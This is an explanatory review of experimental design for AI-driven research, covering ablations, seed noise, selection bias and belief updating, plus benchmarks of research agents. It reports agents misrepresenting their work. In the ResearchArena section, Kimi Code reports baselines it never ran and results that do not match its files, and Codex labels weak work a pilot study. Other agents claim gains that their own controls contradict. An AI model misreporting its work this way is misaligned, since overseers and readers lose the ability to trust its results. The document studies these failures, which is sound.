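When an ablation removes one component, everything else should stay the same, which takes care because removing one thing often changes another. Removing a data filter, for example, leaves more text, so the team has to fix the number of training tokens. It should also tune every version equally, as with any baseline.

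Removing part of a model also makes it smaller, which may hurt performance whichever part is removed. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) handles this with a control that removes the same number of layers as the ablation. If the control hurts performance just as much, the ablation doesn't show that the layers it removed matter more than others.

The way researchers switch a component off can also affect an ablation's result. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes tests of whether language models rely on a shared internal signal. The researchers set the signal to zero, replaced it with an average, or swapped in the signal from an unrelated case. On questions about local information, the first two methods changed the number of correct answers by at most 17, while the swap reduced it by between 8 and 76. The swap may add wrong information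 as well as remove the right information. On questions that required combining information, all three methods reduced the number of correct answers by more than 200, so that result does not depend on which method the researchers used.

### When two components overlap

Suppose another team raises its score from 60 to 63 with three changes: a spam filter, a step that removes duplicate pages, and a longer training schedule. Most of the spam consists of near-identical pages, so either the filter or the deduplication step gets rid of it. Three components have 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team would see these scores if it ran them all:

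| Spam filter | Deduplication | Longer schedule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 63 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 63 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 63 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62 |
| No | No | Yes | 61 |
| No | Yes | No | 62 |
| Yes | No | No | 62 |
| No | No | No | 60 |

A typical ablation study covers only the first four rows, which are the full method and the versions with one component removed. In those rows, the filter and the deduplication step both look useless, but dropping both lowers the score to 61 and removes two thirds of the gain.

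The team can spot the problem without another run, because it already has the old recipe's score. The three removals cost 0, 0 and 1 points, but the total gain is 3, so 2 points are missing. A fifth run, without the filter or deduplication, finds them. The size of the overlap is:

interaction = score(both) − score(filter only) − score(deduplication only) + score(neither)

With the longer schedule in every run, this is 63 − 63 − 63 + 61 = −2. Zero means that the two effects add up, a negative value means that the components overlap, and a positive value means that each works better with the other. If two components work only together, removing either one loses their whole gain, so the separate losses add up to more than the total gain. Comparing the sum of the losses with the total gain can miss interactions, because an overlap in one pair can cancel out a positive interaction in another.

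Adding components to the old recipe one at a time misleads in the opposite direction. Here the separate gains would be 2, 2 and 1 points, which add up to 5.

Running every combination of components soon takes too much compute. Six components have 64 combinations, while testing the full method and each single removal takes only 7 runs. Removing every pair as well would take another 15. A team with limited compute should test the pairs it has some reason to expect will interact, such as two steps that clean the same data.

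*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose components overlap in what they contribute. With all three components, the system succeeds on 97% of tasks at the first attempt. It reaches 95% with only retrieval of past experience, and 93% with only the other two components. But the system collected that experience with the other two components switched on, so the retrieval-only result also depends partly on them.

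Noise can also keep the effects of individual components from adding up to the total gain. *It's Not the Size* (2026) added planning, verification and recovery stages to a small language model, which raised the number of tasks it solved from 16 to 20 out of 24. Removing either planning or recovery lowered that number by one, which leaves half of the gain unexplained, but a difference of one task could easily be chance. With verification and recovery both removed, the system still solved 20 tasks, but its success rate rose from 83% to 91% because two tasks failed to run and were left out of the total.

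### Proposing ablations from a paper

AblationBench, which Abramovich and Chechik presented at ICML 2026, has two tasks. In the author task, a model reads one of 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposes up to five ablations, which a judge compares with the ones the authors ran. In the reviewer task, the model reads one of 350 complete ICLR submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which the judge compares with the ones the paper's reviewers asked for.

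In the author task, a proposal matches one of the paper's ablations if it targets the same component and makes a compatible change. Suppose a paper has four ablations, and two of a model's five proposals match them. Recall is 2/4 = 50%, and precision is 2/5 = 40%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.44 here.

The judge is a majority vote of three language models. They receive the proposals in shuffled order and, in the author task, without a label showing which list came from the paper. To check the judge, Abramovich and Chechik compared its decisions with human labels on 63 plans from the author task and 60 from the reviewer task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.66 on the author task and 0.57 on the reviewer task. This agreement is high enough to separate strong planners from weak ones,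 but a lead of a few points could come from judging errors.

Seven models were tested with a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Five were also tested as agents that could inspect files and run commands. The table gives average recall over the two tasks.

| Model | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39% | 37% |
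| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 33% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4's 45% combines 52% on the author task with 37% on the reviewer task. The tasks are hard to compare because one allows five guesses and the other allows two. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored above the best experts on TasteVal, were not tested, so 45% may well understate what current models can do.

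The agents probably did no better because the whole paper fits into one prompt and they were planning experiments without running them, so they had nothing to discover. Extra steps gave the weaker models more chances to go wrong, while GPT-5.4 did about equally well with or without them. The number of steps an agent took had almost no relation to its score. In a real project, an agent could run a small test before planning the rest, as the agents in the weak-to-strong study did, and AblationBench does not measure that advantage.

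Models found ablations that remove a component more easily than ones that replace it. A replacement requires a sensible alternative, and the models often suggested a different hyperparameter value instead. Some of the removals they proposed were too broad. For a paper that introduced a pretraining method with several parts, Llama 3.1 proposed leaving out pretraining altogether, which would show whether pretraining helps but not which part of the method is responsible.

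Ten PhD students in machine learning each planned the ablations for one paper and reached an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for the best model. Their precision was 1.82 times as high, so much of their advantage came from making fewer irrelevant proposals. The models tended to propose the same number of ablations for every paper. For one paper with a single ablation, Qwen proposed five, mostly small changes to settings. In a laboratory, a superfluous proposal could waste a training run.

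The human score is probably somewhat inflated because Abramovich and Chechik excluded five of the fifteen students for misunderstanding the task or the paper, but did not exclude models for similar mistakes.

### Good ablations that nobody ran

Like TASTE and IdeaTaste, AblationBench uses people's choices as the standard, so a model loses precision if it proposes a better ablation that people didn't choose. The model also gains credit for proposing ablations that papers in the field usually include.

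Abramovich and Chechik checked how often GPT-5.4 proposed valuable ablations that a paper's authors had missed. Of its 105 proposals for the development papers, 58 matched the authors' ablations, and only 7 of the others were valuable. Counting those 7 would raise the share of good proposals from 55% to 62%, which suggests that the benchmark rejected few good ideas. The development papers may have been easier than the test papers, where GPT-5.4's precision was 35%. The benchmark could also reject more good ideas as models improve, since a stronger planner should propose more that the authors missed.

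The check does not address the second problem, which is whether the authors' ablations were informative. Authors decide what to publish, and they have little incentive to include an ablation that shows their new component is useless. A plan also gets no credit for removing two overlapping components together unless the authors did so.

The reviewer task helps with this because it calls for experiments that the authors left out. In 41 of 50 development papers, the authors added the ablations that reviewers suggested. This is some evidence that the suggestions were useful, although authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to agree with reviewers.

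### Expert ratings of ablation designs

Another solution is to judge each design on its merits. In *AbGen*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models the background, method and main results of published papers in natural language processing, and asked them to design an ablation of one named component. The benchmark has 1,500 such cases from 807 papers, and experts rated each model's designs on 100 of them.

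The experts scored importance, faithfulness to the paper's setup, and soundness from 1 to 5. They gave their first scores before seeing the authors' ablation, so that a good design would not lose points for being different. They then saw the authors' version and could adjust their scores if they had missed something.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11. Designs by two human experts averaged 4.80 and the original papers' designs averaged 4.77, with raters not told which were which. The human figures come from only 20 cases, and both experts had helped build the benchmark. Still, the experts designed ablations about as well as the researchers who had run the original studies.

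DeepSeek-R1, the best model, came closer to the experts on importance (4.23 against 4.65) than on faithfulness (4.00 against 4.93). Its designs usually tested something worth knowing, but they contradicted the paper's setup more often than the experts' designs did. An ablation with the wrong baseline or dataset is not a controlled comparison with the main result. The models' designs also often tested only part of the component, left out a comparison group, or gave instructions too vague to follow.

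The average soundness score of 20 poor designs by GPT-4o rose from 2.0 to 4.6 after a researcher gave up to 50 words of feedback on each. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without feedback, because Zhao and colleagues had picked designs with low scores, and a second attempt at a failed task tends to be better.

AbGen's method is hard to scale because language models are poor substitutes for the expert raters. GPT-4.1-mini gave each of the 18 models an average overall score between 4.65 and 4.96, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11. Of the 14 automated judges that Zhao and colleagues tried, the best correlated with the experts at only 0.31 on individual designs. Checking whether two ablations match, as AblationBench's judge does, seems easier for a model than rating quality.

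AbGen and AblationBench test different parts of ablation design. AbGen specifies the component to ablate, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one worth ablating. AblationBench tests that choice, but not whether the resulting experiment would be sound. People outperformed models on both benchmarks, but the models tested in AbGen are now more than a year old.

### Design and implementation in 2025

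*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a third benchmark from that period, scored design and code separately on the same tasks. Its 461 tasks came from 51 published papers. An agent received a research question, an outline of the method and a code repository with the relevant scripts removed. It had to specify the variables, constants and procedure, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion.

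Agents scored lower on design than on implementation in all seven combinations of model and scaffold tested, even though agents at the time wrote much worse code than they do now. With the OpenHands scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 16.0% of the design criteria and 35.0% of the implementation criteria, while o3-mini met 18.4% and 20.3%.

The most common design failure was omitting or misclassifying variables. An agent that holds constant a setting it should vary never runs the comparison that would answer the question. Agents also added things the experiment did not need, such as an extra image model. Kon and colleagues graded designs against the original papers, so, as in AblationBench, an agent could lose points for a sound alternative. Only 0.5% of the best agent's checked attempts were correct at every step and also ran. The models tested are far behind today's, so these scores are useful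 as history.

### What is missing from agents' papers

A good plan helps only if the agent carries it out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* using ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which agents turn a research topic into a finished paper. The agents were Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total.

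The agents were told to follow steps much like those above: plan an ablation for every new component, give at least two baselines the same compute and tuning as their own method, and consider whether extra data or parameters could explain an improvement. They were also warned that an experiment that can't produce a negative result isn't informative. Their failures are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the rules.

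Zhang and colleagues compared each paper with its plan, code and logs. They called a paper underpowered if its evidence was too narrow, such as results from only one small dataset, one model size or one seed. They called it a mismatch when the agent did not do what it had planned or described, such as when it planned a baseline that was missing from the code or an ablation that it never ran.

| Agent | Experiments planned per paper | Underpowered | Plan and execution mismatch |
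|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10.6 | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 5.7 | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 13.2 | 82% | 33% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but produced the weakest evidence. It spent only 4.1 hours per paper, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code, and did not use its full compute budget. In 77% of its papers, the reported results or settings did not match the files, and it sometimes reported baselines that it had never run. Codex reported its work much more accurately, with mismatches of this kind in only 5% of papers, but it often avoided difficult comparisons by calling its work a pilot study. One of its papers tested an idea on a single image model and a single small dataset.

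The instructions may partly explain why some of the papers were underpowered. They specified one fixed seed for the method and all baselines but did not call for repeating the comparison with other seeds. Reviewers then looked for those repeats.

All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers discussed newer ones. This can make a method look like an advance when it is worse than what already exists. Claude Code wrote a paper on how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The work closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but the paper neither cited it nor compared results with it, so readers could not tell whether the paper added anything.

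A reader of the finished paper would often miss these faults. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more computing power would help by having Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on eight H100s instead of one older A6000, with a matched budget. The average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. It rose on three topics, fell on four and stayed the same on one. They conclude that the agents are limited by their ability to design experiments, not by compute.

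This is plausible for Codex, because an agent that plans fewer than six experiments and calls the result a pilot study has little use for seven more GPUs. But with only three papers per topic, and AI reviewers that differed so much in strictness, a change of 0.24 points is weak evidence. The other two agents did not repeat their papers on the faster hardware. Claude Code failed to follow its plan in 21% of its papers on GPU topics and 13% on topics that needed only CPUs, so more compute might have helped it finish some of the missing runs.

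*FARS* (2026) points to the same weakness in a larger project, an automated system whose 140 papers received 282 expert reviews. It concludes that further progress depends less on producing plausible papers than on other abilities, such as designing decisive experiments and checking claims against the underlying files.

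## Telling a real effect from run-to-run noise

The agents in ResearchArena were told to use one fixed seed, so readers of their papers could not tell whether a small gain would recur with a different seed. Running more seeds would have shown this, but it uses compute that could test a new idea, so deciding whether to repeat a run is part of choosing experiments.

### What a repeat is worth

In the recipe example, the filter run yields 1 bit of expected information if its result is clear. Suppose scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The team expects a score of 61 if the filter was responsible and 60 if it was not, so it concludes that the filter was responsible if the score is above 60.5. It will be right about 80% of the time, and the run yields only 0.28 bits.

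If the team runs three seeds and takes the majority verdict, that verdict is right 90% of the time and the team gains 0.52 bits of information. Averaging the three scores instead gains about 0.62 bits, because a score of 62 then counts for more than a score of 60.6.

Three runs take three times as much compute as one but give only about twice the information. If the team had three unrelated questions of this kind, running each once would give 0.83 bits in total, but each answer would have a one in five chance of being wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for an idea the team will revisit anyway, but not for a result that the next ten experiments will build on.

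### How many runs a small effect needs

The calculation above assumes that the team already knows the two possible averages, 60 and 61. Usually it has to estimate the averages of both the new recipe and its control. The standard formula for the number of runs each of them needs is:

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the test detects a real effect of the stated size 80% of the time. Detecting an effect as large as the seed-to-seed standard deviation takes about 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total. An effect twice that size takes about 4 per arm, and an effect half that size takes 63. With three seeds per arm, a common choice, the test would detect an effect of one standard deviation less than a quarter of the time.

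*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compared an agent that had edited itself with the unedited version. In the first test, which used eight seeds per task, almost all the variation in results between tasks came from the seeds. In a second test with 48 new seeds per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts, against 41.6% for the original. The 3.6-point gain had a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2, so it was probably real, but the first test could not have shown it.

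Human researchers also mistake noise for a real effect. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that its most distinctive claim failed when the researchers repeated the training with five seeds. On one measure, the five runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so a single run could have supported almost any conclusion. The paper estimates that with this much variation, a single-run gain of the size usually published in its area is close to a coin flip for telling whether the method helps or hurts.

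Changing only the seed for the initial weights can also understate the noise, because data order and other arbitrary choices affect the score. Fixing all of these choices makes the result look precise, but it then describes only one arbitrary configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 finding that varying many of them at once and averaging the results came close to the ideal estimate with about 51 times less compute.

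### Why the best run looks better than it is

Noise is more misleading when an agent tries many variants and keeps the best. Suppose it tries 20 equally good variants once each. The best score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the winner will look about 1.1 points better than it is. That is more than the gain the recipe team is trying to explain. An agent that always keeps the top validation score will therefore keep some changes that were only lucky, along with real improvements.

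Real variants do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a model of how the lead divides. If s is the standard deviation of the true differences and e is that of the noise, then on average:

real part of the lead = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

lucky part of the lead = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

κ depends only on the number of variants. It is 1.03 for 4 variants, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. When the true differences between variants are as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead is due to noise.

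A lucky score can also block later progress. If the recipe's true average is 60.4 and it scored 61 by chance, a change that raises the average to 60.9 will probably score below 61, and a hill-climber will discard it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. They found signs of it in their experiments, but could not show how many real improvements were discarded because of it.

In those experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions without any training runs, so the noise came mainly from scoring each version on few questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In one test that began from an already good instruction, scores in loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

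### Gaps between validation and test scores

Machine learning agents show a similar gap. In the MLE-bench search study described earlier, Toledo and colleagues found that 9 to 13 percentage points more attempts would have earned a medal if agents had submitted the program with the best test score instead of the best validation score. The agents had already written better programs than the ones they submitted, but passed over them because other programs had higher validation scores.

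Several of the same researchers built a successor system, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that inconsistent scoring had misled the earlier agents, and that the agents had not memorized the validation data. Each agent had split the data and calculated its score in its own way, so a program could win because of an easy split or a bug. AIRA2 splits the data once, scores every program outside the agent's control, and keeps a separate part of the data for choosing the final program.

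On 30 Kaggle competitions, consistent scoring raised the agent's average percentile on the human leaderboard from 56.8 to 71.8 after 24 hours. The gap was larger after 72 hours (56.3 versus 76.0) because the agent without consistent scoring had stopped improving. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the new scoring also prevents bugs such as one that gave every program a perfect score. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues have good evidence against memorization, because choosing the final program with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with data the search hadn't used.

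*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found even smaller gaps. On its eight tasks, agents' validation scores closely tracked their scores on held-out data throughout. Agents did just as well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On the five classification tasks in that test, the gap was at most 1.9 points.

The size of the validation sets largely explains why this looks so different from Hu and Tang's result. If a model is right half the time, its accuracy on 16 questions has a standard deviation of 12.5 points from chance alone. On 5,000 examples, the smallest validation set in Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks, the standard deviation is only 0.7 points.

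However, a small gap does not rule out a lucky training seed. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better, and that model will also do well on the test set. To detect the luck, someone has to train the same recipe again. Bertran and colleagues did something close to this when they gave new agents a description of each method in at most 32 tokens and had them train it from scratch. The new models matched the originals in 38 of 41 cases, but a model counted as a match if it was no more than 5% worse. That tolerance is too wide to confirm a gain of one point on a score of 60.

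### What experts and models did in TasteVal

In TasteVal, people and models have a 40-hour compute budget for all their runs. In the transcripts that Sherburn and Jaffe reviewed, the people behind the strongest human attempts measured the spread between repeated training runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. The training script in the published example task fixes the seed, so a Researcher would have to measure this spread another way, such as by shuffling the documents differently.

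The experts' rule lets through fewer useless changes than if the Researcher kept everything that scored higher, but it also rejects more real improvements. Suppose the spread is one standard deviation and each version has had one run. A useless change will then pass 24% of the time instead of 50%, and a real improvement of one standard deviation will pass 50% of the time instead of 76%.

Because Fable 5.1 rarely repeated runs, Sherburn and Jaffe conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant. They base this on reading a selection of transcripts and do not report how often each model or expert repeated a run.

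Fable 5.1 still had a compute multiplier of 1.72, so the habit can't have hurt its performance much. One reason is that Sherburn and Jaffe designed the tasks to have little noise. Their repeated runs imply that the seed-to-seed standard deviation was about a quarter of the typical change between one experiment and the next. Most changes were therefore large enough to see in a single run, although the small gains late in a project might not have been.

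The strongest models also chose their final submissions well. The validation scores of these submissions were close to their test scores, and the models seldom passed over a much better one. Mid-range models did substantially worse on both. Opus 4.8 chased noise slightly more often when it also wrote the code, possibly because its extra training runs gave it more chances to find one that scored well by luck.

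Fable 5.1 bundled its training runs, while the experts made single changes. Bundling runs is not the same as changing several things at once, and a bundle can contain a proper control. But if the agent looks only at the best result in the bundle, it also selects for the luck described above.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to test only one hypothesis at a time. This makes the project take longer, but each result clearly belongs to one hypothesis. When runs are noisy, testing changes together can take fewer runs. To test the filter and the longer schedule separately with 16 runs per arm, the recipe team would need 48 runs, including 16 of the old recipe. Running all four combinations eight times each would take 32 runs and measure both effects just as precisely, as long as neither change alters the effect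 of the other.

### When single runs are the better choice

Repeating every experiment can be wasteful when an agent has many ideas and little compute. Suppose it has enough compute for 24 runs, and the noise is again 0.6 points. It could try 20 variants once each and use the last four runs to retest the winner, or try six variants with four seeds each. The table applies Hu and Tang's formulas to both plans, with each lead given in points above the average variant.

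| Standard deviation of true differences | Best of 20 single runs: apparent lead | Best of 20 single runs: real lead | Best of 6 variants with 4 seeds: real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |

Running each variant once works better than repeating runs when the variants differ by at least about 0.6 times as much as the noise, because a wider search is more likely to include something good. When the differences are smaller, repeats work better. The four retests matter in every row, because without them the agent would report the apparent lead. The retests must use new seeds, and the agent must leave the original lucky score out of the average.

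The plan also depends on the purpose of the experiment. An agent searching for the best variant can misread a few runs and still find another good one. An ablation is meant only to show what one particular component contributes, so misreading a run gives the agent the wrong answer.

Hu and Tang's experiments support the case for wide search. They ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts, with a fixed number of evaluations. It built up 91 candidate prompts when it used 16 validation questions, but only 9 when it used 256. On one task, the final prompts improved held-out accuracy by about the same amount (18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256). On another, the smaller validation set did slightly better (3.7 points compared with 0.8). With 16 questions, the scores GEPA used to choose its prompts were far too high, but the final prompts were no worse.

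Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help either. One rule chose the best candidate on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. In full runs with 16 questions, runs using this rule ended 1.6 points below runs that kept the highest-scoring candidate, a difference that could be chance. Each half had only eight questions, so both the choice and the check were very noisy, and the result is weak evidence about whether confirming a winner with extra runs would help.

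*PACE* (2026) makes a stronger case for checking whether apparent improvements are real. In its tests, agents that kept every apparent improvement made 13 to 21 changes to themselves per run. An audit with the agent's randomness turned off found that 72% to 100% of these changes were not improvements. Agents that required statistical evidence made fewer than one change per run. The unnecessary changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but did no net damage to the largest. Hu and Tang did not find a similar decline in their preregistered runs. Keeping unnecessary changes seems to be common, but the harm depends on the model and the task.

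### Agents with rules for repeating runs

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) instructs agents to average results over at least three seeds, show error bars, and use spare time to add seeds until the error bars tighten. It also forbids them from picking a seed because it reproduces the expected result. Three seeds per arm can detect an effect of about 2.3 standard deviations with 80% power, so the minimum would catch large differences but miss many small ones.

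Other systems repeat a run only when the first result is unclear. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems that first measures the noise by running an unchanged baseline with several seeds. It tests each new idea with one seed and adds a second only if the first result is inconclusive. The agent then retests its best result on new seeds and counts it as an improvement only if the average gain is at least two standard deviations. Clear failures take one run each, which leaves more compute for close calls.

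The team of agents in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) follows a similar rule. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, it must hold up on a second seed before the team adopts it. The paper compares the team with Karpathy's autoresearch on training a small language model in five minutes, with both starting from the same well-tuned program. The team accepted 7 improvements in 93 experiments, while autoresearch found none in 100. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting program's noise level, so at most six made the program better.

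This shows that an agent can make progress under a rule for repeating runs, but not that the rule caused the progress. The team also had nine agents that shared results and criticized one another's proposals. Gao and colleagues removed four features of the system one at a time to measure how much each contributed, but they did not test the second-seed check this way.

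## Changing a belief after a surprising result

Repeating a run shows whether a surprising result was luck. If the result holds up, the researcher has to decide how far to change her mind. Suppose she is 80% sure that one component of a method causes its gain. She removes the component, and the gain survives. If her belief is right, this outcome had a probability of only 0.1, because another component would have to take over the work or the removal would have to go wrong. If her belief is wrong, the probability was 0.9. Bayes' rule gives her new confidence:

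P(right | gain survives) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Her confidence should fall from 80% to 31%. A second, independent test with the same outcome should lower it to about 5%.

How confident a researcher should be after a surprising result depends heavily on how confident they were before it. A researcher who was 99% sure beforehand should still be 92% sure after the first test. An agent that keeps its belief after contrary evidence may therefore not have made a mistake, but its confidence should still drop.

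### Noticing, updating and acting

Before an agent can change a belief, it has to notice that a result conflicts with it, which requires some idea of what result the belief implied. A hill-climbing agent that only checks whether the score rose may never notice that a gain remained when the belief implied it would disappear.

The agent then has to lower its confidence and choose its next experiment accordingly. Tuning the component further is a reasonable use of compute at 80% confidence, but at 31% it makes more sense to remove one of the other components.

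An agent can gather the right evidence and still not use it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether embeddings (lists of numbers that represent data) improved a model's predictions. It planned controls with shuffled embeddings and different seeds, and wrote a rule in advance for when to qualify its claim. The controls changed the result as much as the real embeddings did, but the agent presented the improvement in its draft's abstract without applying the rule. After a reviewer objected, the agent wrote that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

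Weak checking of this kind seems common. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, found "lenient self-verification" in 58 of 64 submissions. The term covers both accepting a result despite contrary evidence and relying on overly limited checks, so the count does not show how often agents overlooked a contradiction.

### Checking for a bug

Suspecting a bug is often a sensible first reaction to a surprise. In the example, the gain would remain if a faulty setting had left the component switched on. The researcher can run both versions with the same seed and compare their losses. If the losses are identical at every step, the setting almost certainly did nothing. She can also remove something known to matter and check that the score falls, which tests whether her measurement can detect a drop.

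If she finds no bugs, the surprising result should lower her confidence more. Suppose possible bugs accounted for half of the 0.1. Ruling them out leaves 0.05, so her confidence should fall to 18% instead of 31%.

An agent can keep almost any belief if it blames surprising results on bugs without checking. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its spectra. The model simulated the spectrum of its candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote that the candidate was wrong but submitted it anyway, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors. It did not test the simulator, for example on a molecule with a known spectrum.

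### How often agents revise their beliefs

That example comes from a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Four of the domains mainly involved carrying out a procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, operating an atomic force microscope, and training machine learning models to predict material properties. Another was planning chemical syntheses. The other three required agents to form and test hypotheses about an unknown molecule, the ions in a solution, or a hidden electrical circuit.

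To study the agents' reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. The model then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched these links for patterns. For example, they counted evidence as ignored if it had no link to a later judgment or hypothesis.

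Agents ignored evidence in 68% of all transcripts, revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and revised no beliefs in 71%. The table gives the figures for each model.

| Pattern in the transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
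| Never revised a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |

A transcript counted toward the 68% if it had even one unused result, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The labeling rules also treated every tool output as evidence, even from a routine step such as copying a file. This may be why the rate was highest in the procedural domains (82%) and lowest in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). It may also be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls, had the highest rate of ignored evidence even though it revised its beliefs most often.

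The 26% is hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are clearer failures, and they appeared in no more than about a quarter of any model's transcripts. The figures themselves are also in some doubt, since a passage in the paper's appendix gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's revision rate as 4%, not 41%, although 41% fits the overall average better.

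In another test, agents had to continue from a nearly complete transcript of a failed attempt. They rarely recovered from the inherited mistakes on the molecule and ion tasks, where their success rate fell to 12% or less. Their success rate stayed at 40% or more on the machine learning task, perhaps because an agent there can evaluate its model and see that it falls short. On the ion task, repeating the failed steps also used up some of a limited sample, so the agents' reluctance to change course may not explain the whole drop.

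Ríos-García and colleagues then estimated how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to success on the tasks. Differences in the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, compared with 1.5% for the scaffold. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears, because the percentages measure success on tasks, not whether agents revised their beliefs. The two scaffolds were also simple loops that differed mainly in how the model called its tools, and all the labeled transcripts came from one of them. The robot navigation agents described earlier had to write down in advance what result would prove them wrong, but neither scaffold required this.

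*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a scaffold that required agents to state how strongly they believed each hypothesis and to link every change in belief to evidence. Agents using this protocol explicitly revised their beliefs, while agents that only made plans did not. However, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was eventually supported. If agents are well calibrated, about one in five of the hypotheses they consider 80% likely should be false. These agents may have stated their initial beliefs too cautiously or chosen tests that their favorite hypotheses were likely to pass.

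Agents may also reject a belief that someone else gave them more readily than one they formed themselves. In a physics experiment in *Position* (2026), an agent started with a false belief about electrons and rejected it after looking at the data. It then chose its own way of identifying particles and defended it with three claims that its own tables contradicted. Four of the 15 agents outside the control group defended a measurement with physics that did not match their data.

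### When the data contradict what a model knows

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested how agents respond to changed evidence by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice biology questions. They removed the evidence for the correct answer in one version of each dataset and reversed it in another, so that the data supported a different option. They also asked the questions without any data.

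For one question, an agent running Opus 5.5 had to say which gene identifies a type of cell that lines blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

The table gives the average results for three Claude models: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

| Data | Credit for the original answer | Average stated confidence |
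|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90 out of 100 |
| None | 83% | Not reported |
| Evidence removed | 77% | 69 out of 100 |
| Evidence reversed | 30% | 77 out of 100 |

The 77% is the average credit that the benchmark still gave for the original answers after the evidence was removed, not the share of agents that failed to notice the removal. The agents had to choose one of the options, and they could often find the right one from memory or by eliminating the others. Removing evidence for a belief, unlike providing evidence against it, should only return an agent to what it believed before it saw the data, and these agents could already answer 83% of the questions without data.

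Agents stated in only 35% of runs that the remaining data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, credit for the original answers fell by more than half, while accuracy on the original data stayed the same. Agents had therefore often noticed the problem but had no answer option that let them act on it.

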